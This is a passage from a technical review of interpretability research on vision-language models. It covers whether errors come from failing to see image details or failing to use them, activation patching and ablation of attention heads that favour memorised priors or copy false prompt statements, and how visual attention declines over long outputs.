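In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which the picture begins to affect the answer. They ran each question with and without the picture and measured the distance between the two vectors at the last position in each layer. They compared questions where removing the picture changed the answer with questions where it did not. The distances were similar in both groups in the earlier layers, then diverged. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the divergence began around layers 18 to 20, close to the average crossover in Qwen2-VL at layer 20 of 28. The pattern held across ten models and six datasets.

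Some divergence is inevitable, since different answers require different vectors at the end. The experiment shows that the divergence comes late, about 60% of the way through the layers in three sizes of Gemma-3.

Long and colleagues average the distance over all layers from that point on and call the result total visual integration. On VLind-Bench, its rank correlation with correct answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 0.72, compared with 0.30 for the change in the output and 0.09 for attention to the image. But for InternVL3-8B on ViLP, another benchmark with misleading priors, it did only about as well as the output measure (0.57 and 0.56). On such benchmarks the answer without the picture is often wrong, so any good measure of the picture's influence should correlate with accuracy.

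The correlation nearly disappeared or turned negative on VLind-Bench when Long and colleagues compared logit-lens readings instead of the vectors themselves. The lens evidently misses much of the picture's effect at the answer position, so it may not show the exact layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow".

Low visual integration doesn't show whether the model failed to see the relevant detail or failed to use it. The vectors with and without the picture would stay close whether the image tokens lacked that detail or the answer position took nothing from them. As with visual dependency, a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A method that raises attention to the image increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual integration score from 0.038 to 0.144, but its accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%.

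### Encoders that outperform the whole model

Researchers can also compare a model with its own vision encoder. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that models fail at simple tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap. But in two small open models, a linear probe on the projector's output vectors solved two such tasks with at least 99.58% accuracy, so the detail had reached the language model.

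*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between pictures. The complete models did far worse than a direct readout of their encoders, often near chance. Probes throughout the language model were about as accurate as the encoder readout, so the information was not lost inside the language model. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Training only the language model helped more than training only the encoder or only the projector.

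Fu and colleagues also report that the models' multiple-choice answers resembled those they gave without a picture. This resemblance could partly come from a preference for certain answer letters. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that if calibrating the outputs closes a gap between what a model sees and what it answers, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure.

Some of these errors may occur because the model lacks a skill, not because a prior overrides the image. A researcher's program matches points directly from the encoder by comparing patches in two pictures and picking the most similar pair. A language model has to learn an equivalent computation and then give the result as a letter. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match familiar, nameable things much better than unfamiliar ones, even when the models' vectors keep the necessary detail. Training on the task also improved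 matching on new shapes, which suggests that the models had not learned how to match.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, made a similar comparison within the language model. They used value vectors, which hold the content that attention heads copy from each image token. For three tasks, they checked whether a simple comparison of these vectors gave the right answer when the model did not:

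| Task | Model right | Only value vectors right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture has the same art style? | 53.8% | 33.3% | 12.9% |
| Which picture looks most similar? | 79.3% | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| Which point matches this one? | 36.0% | 7.5% | 56.5% |

The value vectors gave the right answer on 72% of the model's errors about art style but only 12% of its errors in matching points. Only part of the 72% is evidence that the model saw the style, because guessing between the two options would get half of those errors right. Still, the value vectors scored 81% on art style overall, well above the model's 54%. On the matching task, most errors could be failures to see, or the comparison of vectors may have been too crude to detect what the model saw.

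The same study found that visual information was already missing before the language model processed the image. LLaVA-OneVision uses a further-trained version of an encoder called SigLIP. The original SigLIP outperformed LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens on all six of the study's visual tests. On one test of outlining objects, SigLIP scored 59.1 and the image tokens scored 51.1. The best value vectors scored 54.6, recovering part of the loss.

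### Attention on the evidence, and still a wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used photographs and documents in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Vo and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details of flags, logos and three-legged animals while giving the count that would be correct for the unaltered versions.

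Liu, Chen and colleagues take this attention as a sign that the model perceived the evidence, but a model can attend to the right part of the image and still misread it.

They also used the attention to darken everything except the likely evidence, then gave the model the altered picture. This raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across eight models on four tests that mostly involve reading text. The gain doesn't show that the models had already encoded the answer, because the encoder processed a new picture with less clutter. For four of the eight models, those in the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, the attention came from Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's gain of 11.1 points, the largest of all, therefore isn't evidence of where that model's own attention had been.

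### Details that never reach the language model

The clearest evidence that models fail to see comes from small details. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got wrong at first but answered correctly after a zoom into the relevant region. In the hardest condition, the first picture had about a seventeenth of the original pixels.

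For each error, they looked for the smallest intervention that would have corrected it. The options, from smallest to largest, were to reuse the region's existing image tokens, isolate the region without enlarging it, enlarge the pixels the model had already received, and supply the original pixels. A fix counted only if the same operation on a random region did not correct the error.

At the lowest resolution, reusing the existing tokens fixed only 4 to 19% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging the pixels that the model had already received fixed 47 to 73%. In one example, a person could see purple in the small crop, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colour only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eightfold per side. The model needed new pixels in 23% of cases on V\*, a test of small objects, and in 50% on questions about text in photographs. When the researchers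 instead reduced the images to a quarter of their pixels, these shares fell to 12% and 23%.

Ge and colleagues emphasise that most of these errors did not come from missing pixels. More relevant here, the existing tokens were rarely enough. The encoder had received the detail but apparently not passed it on in a form the language model could use. The researchers note that more elaborate ways of reusing the tokens might extract more. The sample contains only errors that zooming corrects, so it can't show how common such failures are among all errors.

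Higher resolution doesn't remove the problem entirely. On V\*, zooming added 11 to 15 points for two Qwen models that had already received the full-resolution picture, even though zooming supplied no new pixels. *ResVision* (2026) reports a related loss in the newer Qwen 3.8. Fine patterns weakened between the encoder's first step and its final image tokens, and became harder to tell apart and harder for a linear probe to recover.

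A faint detail can also make a model more likely to follow a strong prior. When pictures and passages conflicted, blurring the picture gradually shifted the models towards the text. An error about a small or blurred blue strawberry may therefore be partly a failure to see the color and partly a failure to use what was seen, and a probe that returns only "present" or "absent" would not show this.

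### Which tasks fall on which side?

When a model misnames the colour of a large object, the problem is mostly that it fails to use what it saw, although the evidence from recoloured pictures is weaker than the reported correlations suggest. The same seems true of counting a few clear objects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the count in Qwen3-VL with over 99% accuracy, in both the visual module and the first 40 layers of the language model, even when the model's answer was wrong. In a causal test, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that strengthening the direction that encodes the count improved accuracy, while pushing in random directions as a control reduced it.

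When a model misreads small text or misidentifies a small object, it has often failed to see the detail, especially if it shrank the picture first. When it confuses closely related categories, such as bird species, it may have failed to see the differences or failed to use them. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that a stronger encoder improves classification of such categories but has little effect on general benchmark scores. According to *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), models in specialised domains have more trouble linking visual features to the right category than telling the features apart.

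For errors in three-dimensional judgment, it is harder to tell whether the model failed to see or failed to use what it saw. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested probes on 14 encoders. Some results were close to those for shuffled labels, which would fit encoders that lacked the information. But the probes used the average of all patches, which may have removed the spatial detail the tasks required. A model with a weak encoder can also still answer correctly. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) restricted the exchange of information between the encoder's patches, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

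## Which parts of the network choose between the sources?

When a model has encoded that a strawberry in the image is blue and still answers "red", some part of the network must have given the usual colour more influence. Attention maps and logit-lens readings can suggest which part, but they can't show that it affected the answer. To test this, researchers change a component while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

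### Swapping a component or removing it

Activation patching uses two runs that end in different answers. Researchers record the internal vectors of one run, the source. They then repeat the other run, the target, with one recorded vector in place of its own, which the later layers then use. If the answer moves towards the source run's answer, the swapped vector holds enough information to cause that shift.

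Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average. If the answer changes, the component was necessary. Patching instead tests whether a component is sufficient, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two heads both copy "red" to the last position, removing either one may not change the answer, because the other still copies it.

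The restoration score measures how much of the difference between the two runs a patch reproduces:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \Delta = z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}}$$

Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 points in the target run, and "blue" leads by 5 in the source run. If patching one head cuts the lead of "red" to 1 point, the restoration score is (1 − 3)/(−5 − 3) = 0.25. The head accounts for a quarter of the difference, but the model still answers "red". Many papers therefore also report the flip rate, the share of examples where the top answer changes.

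### One picture, two questions

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, by Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, applies both methods to Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT 7B and PaliGemma (3B and 10B). Both runs use the same recoloured picture and differ only in the question, which is either "What color is this strawberry here?", to elicit the picture's colour, or "What color is a strawberry usually?", to elicit the memorised one.

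The models answered the second question correctly for at least 91% of the ordinary pictures but only 18 to 56% of the recoloured ones, because they tended to name the colour they saw. For each model, the analysis covers only the pictures for which that model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467.

The researchers patched each attention head separately at the last position, in both directions. Most heads had restoration scores near zero. The researchers selected the heads that were more than two standard deviations from the mean along the main direction of variation, which came to 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. That percentage is weak evidence of a sparse mechanism, since the same cutoff would select about 4.6% of heads if the scores were normally distributed.

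Ablation is the better test. Most of the selected heads were "promoting" heads, which move the answer towards the source run's answer when patched. The researchers set the output of all promoting heads to zero at the last position and counted how many answers changed:

| Model | Heads removed | Answers from memory changed | Answers from the picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
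| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly named the picture's colour whichever question they received. General damage can't explain this result, because the models could still answer from the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and need a few heads to override that default when answering from memory.

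Narrow margins could explain part of the asymmetry. The models got the "usually" question wrong on most recoloured pictures, so their correct answers may have been won only narrowly, and a disturbance of the same size changes more answers when margins are narrow. The choice of runs also matters, because heads that differ between the two questions are likely to include those that respond to the word "usually". A model that has lost those heads may simply behave as if asked about the picture.

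The researchers therefore repeated the selection with the question fixed and the picture changed from recoloured to ordinary. Ablating the heads they found this way changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers from the picture. They take this to support the same conclusion, since 40.6% is still well below 68%. In three models, however, the pattern reversed, and the ablation changed a larger share of the answers from the picture than of those from memory: 40.6% against 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 32.1% against 3.8% in LLaVA-NeXT, and 9.0% against 0.5% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In the two PaliGemma models, it still changed a larger share of the answers from memory.

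There is good evidence that answers from memory depend on a small group of heads. The evidence that answers from the picture need no such group is weaker, because a different way of selecting heads found one in three of the five models. Lietzow and colleagues suggest pairing each of the two questions with each of the two pictures, which would separate the effect of the question from that of the conflict.

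The models also differ in how much they rely on any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of the answers from memory. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing a single head never changed more than 9.4%. For 85.5% of the pictures where removing the whole group changed that model's answer, no single head's removal was enough to change it. A search that removes one head at a time would have missed most of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

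Feed-forward blocks had smaller and less consistent effects than heads. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where removing a few late blocks changed 74.0% of the memory-based answers, not far below the figure for heads. The researchers suggest that these blocks amplify a memorised answer once the heads have selected it.

### Routing heads and writing heads

To see what the selected heads do, Lietzow and colleagues took the difference between each head's output under the two questions and read it with the logit lens. In every model, a small set of late heads had the picture's colour among their top 20 words in over 80% of cases. The researchers call these writing heads, because they add the answer directly to the residual stream. Most of the other selected heads almost never gave the colour, although they were necessary as a group. These are what the researchers call routing heads, which affect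 what information later components receive.

In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put on average 0.19 to 0.24 more of their attention on the image when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, they put about the same share of their attention on the image for both questions, so the difference must be in the vectors they copied. A detector that measures only how much these heads attend to the image could therefore work on Qwen2.5-VL but fail on PaliGemma.

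The evidence for routing rests partly on finding no readable colour in a head's output. The logit lens can miss content that is present, as the LatentLens results showed for image tokens, so some routing heads may carry the colour in a form that only later layers convert into a word.

The division into promoting and suppressing heads does not depend on colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure with 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, a benchmark of images that violate common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. A model should answer "snow" when asked what a snowplow generally clears and "sand" when asked about the picture. They searched for the heads from scratch and recovered every promoting head found earlier in PaliGemma 10B, all but one or two in PaliGemma 3B and both Qwen models, and 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT, the lowest share.

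Ablation changed 38 to 59% of the answers from memory and 4 to 14% of those from the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 examples, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT. The replication again contrasts "here" with a word such as "generally", so it doesn't rule out that the heads respond mainly to the wording.

### Letting the sentence run on

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, avoid that problem by using a single prompt that mentions neither the picture nor what is usual. Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, pairs the WHOOPS! pictures with unfinished sentences. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the picture lowers that to 17%, and "sun" gets 26%. In both LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 12B, the usual word remained more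 probable than the word matching the picture in only about a quarter of the more than 400 examples.

The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last position. They selected the 20 heads that most often favoured the usual word and the 20 that most often favoured the picture's word. Both groups were mostly in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the picture's word put about 60% of their attention on image tokens, compared with just under 30% for the heads favouring the usual word and 22% for the average head.

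They then changed the attention weights at the last position, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change:

$$\alpha_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{image}} \qquad \alpha_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1 + \lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{text}}$$

The intervention changed image weights in the heads favouring the picture and text weights in the heads favouring memory. This raised the share of examples where the usual word led from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from roughly 20% to 83% in Gemma 3. The reverse change lowered the share to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Making the same changes in 100 random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters.

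However, the intervention is much stronger than an ablation. At $\lambda = 3$, it multiplies the image weights by −2 and the text weights by 4, so the heads subtract image content, whereas an ablation would only leave it out. The reported share is also based on comparing only two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the usual word fell from an average rank of 3 to 31 among all possible next words, so the intervention often ranked "moon" above "sun" without making "moon" the likely continuation.

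Ortu and colleagues argue that the heads favouring the picture specialise in cases where it conflicts with what the model expects. When they removed these heads' attention to the image, accuracy on POPE stayed at 84% for Gemma 3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT, whereas removing the picture reduced it to chance. But this test used $\lambda = 1$, a weaker setting than the one above, and other heads could have supplied the same information. The models therefore don't need these heads to answer ordinary questions, but may still use them.

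The procedure tends to select the same heads when given other pictures. On Visual-Counterfact, it selected 13 of the same 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of 20 in Gemma 3, along with 10 of the 20 memory-favouring heads. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

### Heads that copy a false statement

A false statement in the prompt gives the network something to copy. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe more objects than a picture showed, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. The prompts overstated the count by one to five, and the pictures were ones that the model had counted correctly when asked directly.

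They ablated one head at a time, replacing its output at every position with its average over positions. This removes what the head contributes to particular tokens while leaving its typical output in place. They ranked the heads by how often the ablation turned the false count into the true one, then removed the top ones together:

| Model | Heads removed | Repeated the false count | Gave the true count | Correct when asked "How many?" |
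|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% | 76.9% → 81.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 78.5% → 79.3% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

The models could still count after the ablation, so the heads apparently help to pass on the prompt's number and play little part in counting. However, about a fifth to a quarter of the descriptions then contained neither the true count nor the prompt's number. The number of heads removed also matters. In Qwen2-VL, removing the top three corrected 67% of the false counts, but removing the top ten corrected only 3%, because it began to disrupt the model's writing in general.

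The same heads also affected how often the models repeated a false colour from the prompt, as in "Describe the purple banana". Repetition fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The researchers had chosen these heads using counting questions, so this is good evidence that the heads copy more than numbers. It is weaker evidence about whether the models then rely on the image, because the pictures apparently showed objects in their ordinary colours. A model that switches from "purple" to "yellow" may be using either the picture or its memory of bananas.

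Many of the influential heads are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. These two models have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. So the copying probably comes from the language model and predates any training on images.

Attention maps would not have identified these heads. LLaVA-OneVision's most influential head attends almost entirely to nearby text, while Janus-Pro's most influential head attends mostly to image tokens.

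There may also be heads that counteract a false statement. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) patched heads from a run without a conflict into a run where the text and picture disagreed about an object. Some patches made the wrong object less likely, which suggests that those heads had contributed to the error. Others made it more likely, which suggests that those heads had counteracted the error.

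Feed-forward blocks matter more in some of these conflicts. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled dataset where a statement contradicts the picture. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture in only 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Replacing the output of feed-forward blocks, in the layers where each model's answer became settled, changed the answer in 73.3% of the cases where Qwen had followed the text, but in only 23.4% of such cases for LLaVA. The blocks pushed the answer towards the text only when a conflicting statement was present, so the paper describes them as amplifiers. Lietzow and colleagues attributed the same role to feed-forward blocks for memorised colours.

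### Objects that are likely but absent

A model may report a microwave in a picture of a kitchen that has none, even when the prompt makes no false claim and no object has been recoloured. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, using the adversarial version of POPE, which asks about objects that often appear with those in the picture. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each.

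The patching experiment added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward sublayer to its value in the clean run. The indirect effect is how much restoring the sublayer raises the score of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one. Sublayers with a larger normalised effect when the model was right form the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated form the "hallucination pathway".

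The two pathways cover much of the network: 26 of the 72 sublayers in Qwen3-VL-8B and 48 of the 64 in LLaVA-v1.6. An attention sublayer contains all the heads of its layer, so only a few heads could be influential, but these figures don't show which ones.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues emphasise that restoring a sublayer in the grounding pathway favoured the correct answer on average when the model had been right, but the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. They conclude that language expectations had taken over the grounding components. However, the clean run favours the wrong answer in every hallucinated case, so restoring any sublayer that carries its influence should tend to favour that answer too. The same reversal would appear if the sublayer had accurately passed on information from a misread image.

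The suppression test is stronger. Scaling down the hallucination pathway reduced false claims that an object was present by 40 to 76% on 400 new questions, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Scaling random sublayers tended to increase such claims. Where accuracy did not rise despite fewer false "yes" answers, the models must have made new errors, presumably by missing objects that were there. Some of the improvement may be a general shift towards "no". In LLaVA-v1.6, the rate of false claims fell from 5.0 to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers.

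*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) studies individual heads, using captions instead of yes/no answers. It ranks the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much their attention to the image drops around invented objects, then tests candidates by ablation and keeps 32. Training a small add-on restricted to these heads reduced hallucination, while the same training on random heads from the same layers did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the 32 heads are useful places to intervene, but doesn't show that they cause the errors.

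### Why patching the last position works in one study and fails in another

Lietzow and colleagues changed many answers by patching only the last position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed almost none this way, but changed most of them by patching every position. They conclude that the standard last-position method fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

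Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept the question the same and swapped a recoloured picture for an ordinary one, so the two runs first differ at the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed the question. Because the question comes after the image, the image tokens are identical in both runs, and any difference must arise in the question and reach the last position from there.

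Depth explains most of the disagreement, however. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to change the answer from the picture's colour to the usual one. In the three models for which they illustrate the patching, they patched layers 38 to 64% of the way through the network. When Lietzow and colleagues patched in the same direction at the last position, they didn't change half of the answers until 75 to 97% of the way through (layer 31 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT). Based on their results, a patch in the middle of the network would also be expected to mostly fail.

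The check with two pictures supports this explanation. Lietzow and colleagues changed the picture and kept the question, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did, and patching the last position still restored the other run's answer in the second half of the network. This patching has to work at the final layer, because the vector at the last position alone determines the next word. Its failure in the middle of the network shows that the colour had not yet reached that position.

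*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar movement in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The benefit of copying in image-token vectors from a matching run fell from 0.960 at the first block to 0.374 at block 24. The benefit of copying in text-token vectors rose from zero in the earliest blocks to 0.364 at block 24. Copying in both at block 24 gave a benefit of 0.879, more than the sum of the two, so by then the model was using information held in both places.

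The route by which image information reaches the last position seems to depend on the task. The heads that Ortu and colleagues found take it directly from image tokens. A 2026 paper on personalised safety with the same main title as theirs, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found that the image's effect on a safety judgment reached the last position mostly through text tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* had found a similar split between recognising objects and judging relations, and the main routes stayed the same when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer. Naming a colour is close to recognising an object, which may be why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues saw almost no change when they patched only text tokens.

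The positions at which each study intervened also help explain why the influential heads appear in late layers in one study and early layers in another. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so they could not detect a first-layer head that acts on the word "four" in the prompt. Rudman and colleagues could detect such a head because they ablated heads at every position.

### When does the picture win?

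The claim that vision is the default seems to contradict the results for false counts and for LLaVA-v1.6 on CLEVR-CONFLICT. But the tests put different rivals against the picture:

| Test | Rival to the picture | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lietzow and colleagues | Memorised colour | Asks for the usual colour | Models give the usual colour for only 18–56% of pictures |
| Ortu and colleagues | Memorised fact | Leaves a sentence unfinished | The picture's word leads in about three quarters of cases |
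| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Memorised colour | Asks for the object's colour | The picture's colour leads in 58–96% of cases |
| Rudman and colleagues | False count in the prompt | Asks for a description and assumes the count | Models give the true count in 31–46% of descriptions |
| CLEVR-CONFLICT | False statement in the prompt | Contradicts the picture | Models follow the picture in 9% or 81% of cases |

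When an image shows a large patch of colour that conflicts with a memorised colour, the model usually answers with the colour in the image, even when the question asks for the memorised one. It follows the image less often when the conflict is with a statement in the prompt, which fits the Bayesian finding that a passage often supplies more evidence than a picture. The model can also answer from memory despite the image, as with the three-legged birds in VLMBias, where the altered detail is small and the model has to count.

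Models are also more likely to follow a false prompt when the visual evidence is weak. The models that Rudman and colleagues tested usually gave the true count for images with two to four objects. With more than four, they repeated the prompt's false count in up to 80 to 90% of descriptions. A model was more likely to repeat the false count if it had been less confident of the true one when asked directly. This correlation was moderate in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

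The competing source and the prompt don't fully explain which source a model follows, since LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL behaved in nearly opposite ways on the same dataset. *Mixed Signals* also found large differences between models and tasks when it tested mismatched pictures and texts in mathematics, science and visual description. The gap between answers following the picture and answers following the text ranged from 56.8 points in favour of the picture to 85.1 in favour of the text.

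"Default" has a narrower meaning in the ablation experiments, where it refers to the answer that remains after the heads supporting the rival answer are removed. By that definition, the false-count results agree with those of Lietzow and colleagues, because removing the copying heads mostly restored the true count. However, both studies selected pictures that the model could already read correctly. If the model had misread a picture, removing the heads supporting the rival answer might have exposed a different wrong answer.

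### Do the three rivals share heads?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the same heads support invented objects, memorised facts and false statements in one model. The nearest comparison is *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which studies conflicts between picture and text, picture and memory, and memory and text. Probes of the same design could detect all three types of conflict, and interventions guided by the probes affected them all. According to the paper, this does not make the mechanisms identical. The study also does not compare heads or include objects that are merely likely given the scene.

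The published lists weakly suggest that different heads support memorised answers and copy false counts. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the heads that support memorised answers are all in layers 17 to 26. In Qwen2-VL 7B, the top ten heads that copy false counts are all in layers 0 to 15, so the two lists don't overlap. But these are different versions of the model, and the two studies intervened at different positions. These differences could separate the lists even if some heads do both jobs.

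Liu, Zhong and colleagues used questions about objects to find components involved in inventing objects, then suppressed those components on AMBER to see whether other kinds of error fell too. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47% in three of the five models. Errors about attributes, which include colour, fell meaningfully in only two, by 17 and 23%. This suggests that objects and attributes rely on at least partly separate components, although an attribute error on AMBER can also be a simple misreading of the image, with no memorised rival. A direct test would find the heads for each rival in the same model, using the same positions, and then ablate each group on the other two tasks.

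## Does the model stop consulting the image as its answer grows?

The patching and ablation experiments mostly examine a single moment, when the model is about to name a colour, a number or an object, but a long description contains many such moments. The image tokens stay near the start of the sequence while the text after them grows, and many papers report that models attend to the image less as they write. Some call this visual forgetting and attribute hallucination to it. Showing that the decline does any harm is much harder than measuring it.

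### How far attention falls

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, had eight open models describe 500 photographs. They divided each caption into 20 equal parts and averaged the visual attention ratio over all layers and heads. From the first part to the last, the ratio fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by between 53% (InternVL3) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in the other seven models. In the three models plotted head by head, 91.1 to 99.5% of heads attended less to the image in the last fifth of the caption than in the first fifth.

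Within the same caption, invented objects appeared on average 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points further along than real ones, depending on the model. Attention to the image was also lower for invented objects, but only by 0.1 to 9.7%, whereas it fell by more than half over the caption. Even this gap could be due to their later position, which detectors can also use as a shortcut. Captions usually begin with large, obvious objects and end with small or uncertain ones, so a drop in attention isn't needed to explain the late errors.

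The model's output also comes to depend less on the image. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, compared the next-word distributions with and without the image tokens, using the Hellinger distance in place of the KL divergence:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no words. It dropped steeply as the text grew.

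This could happen even if the model doesn't neglect the image, because it can copy words it has already written. If "blue" first has a probability of 0.9 with the picture of the strawberry and 0.1 without it, and "red" takes the rest, the distance is 0.63. At the next mention, "blue" might have a probability of 0.98 with the picture and 0.95 without it, which reduces the distance to 0.06. Anand and colleagues likewise note that visual information carries over into the generated text.

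### How much of the fall is dilution?

An attention head's weights sum to one, so every new text token takes some weight from the tokens already there. If attention were uniform, 576 image tokens alongside 60 text tokens would receive 91% of the weight. After 1,000 more text tokens, they would receive 35%, even though the head scores each image token exactly as before. In *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) derive the general relation that the image's share is roughly the number of image tokens divided by the sequence length. They call this decline forgetting.

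Yang and colleagues attribute the whole decline to dilution, but their argument assumes a fixed query, whereas each new word brings a new one. Simple arithmetic can't establish how much dilution contributes either, because the result depends on the assumed attention weights. For a caption of 100 tokens after a prompt of 60, uniform attention across all tokens, including 576 image tokens, would predict a fall of only 14%. If the image instead starts with 20% of the attention and the text's total weight grows in proportion to its length, the image's share falls by 57%, which is within the measured range. If the image still starts with 20% but the start-of-text marker holds half of the attention at the outset and its match score stays the same, the fall is 33%.

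InstructBLIP had the smallest decline of the eight models, which contradicts the simplest version of this account. It uses only 32 image tokens, so under uniform attention the image's share should fall by 52% over the same caption, much more than in a model with 576. Something other than the number of tokens must therefore affect the decline.

Despite dilution, a head can still retrieve a particular detail if its query clearly matches one image patch. If one image token's match score is 10 points above all the others, that token receives 97% of the attention weight among 636 tokens and 93% among 1,636. If its score is only 2 points higher, its weight falls from 1.15% to 0.45%. A long text therefore mostly weakens attention that is spread across the image.

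Most published measurements don't correct for dilution. Yang and colleagues use raw shares, as do Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. Wang, Xiong and colleagues divided late attention to the image by early attention in solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found an average ratio of 0.680 for correct solutions and 0.532 for incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions are often longer, which dilutes attention more; in the study of long reasoning described earlier, they averaged 547 tokens and correct ones 418. At those lengths, with 576 image tokens, uniform attention would give a ratio between the second half and the first of about 0.78 for correct solutions and 0.74 for incorrect ones. So length probably explains only part of the gap. Harder problems could still cause both the errors and the lower attention.

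Comparing attention within the image removes dilution, because both shares have the same denominator, which cancels. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the fraction of image attention that went to regions relevant to the question. This fraction stayed higher for correct answers as reasoning went on. The result is better evidence of a change in what the model attends to, but it comes from the final layer, and *SAGE* found that attention matches the positions of named objects best in the middle layers. It also doesn't show whether the model attends to the image less overall.

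Another option is to use the match scores before the softmax, which additional tokens cannot dilute. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, found that text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average in Qwen3-VL-8B. But they measured this at the first word of the answer, so the result shows that the model favors text from the start, not that this preference grows. The factor of 2.5 is also hard to interpret, because adding the same constant to every score would change it without changing the attention weights.

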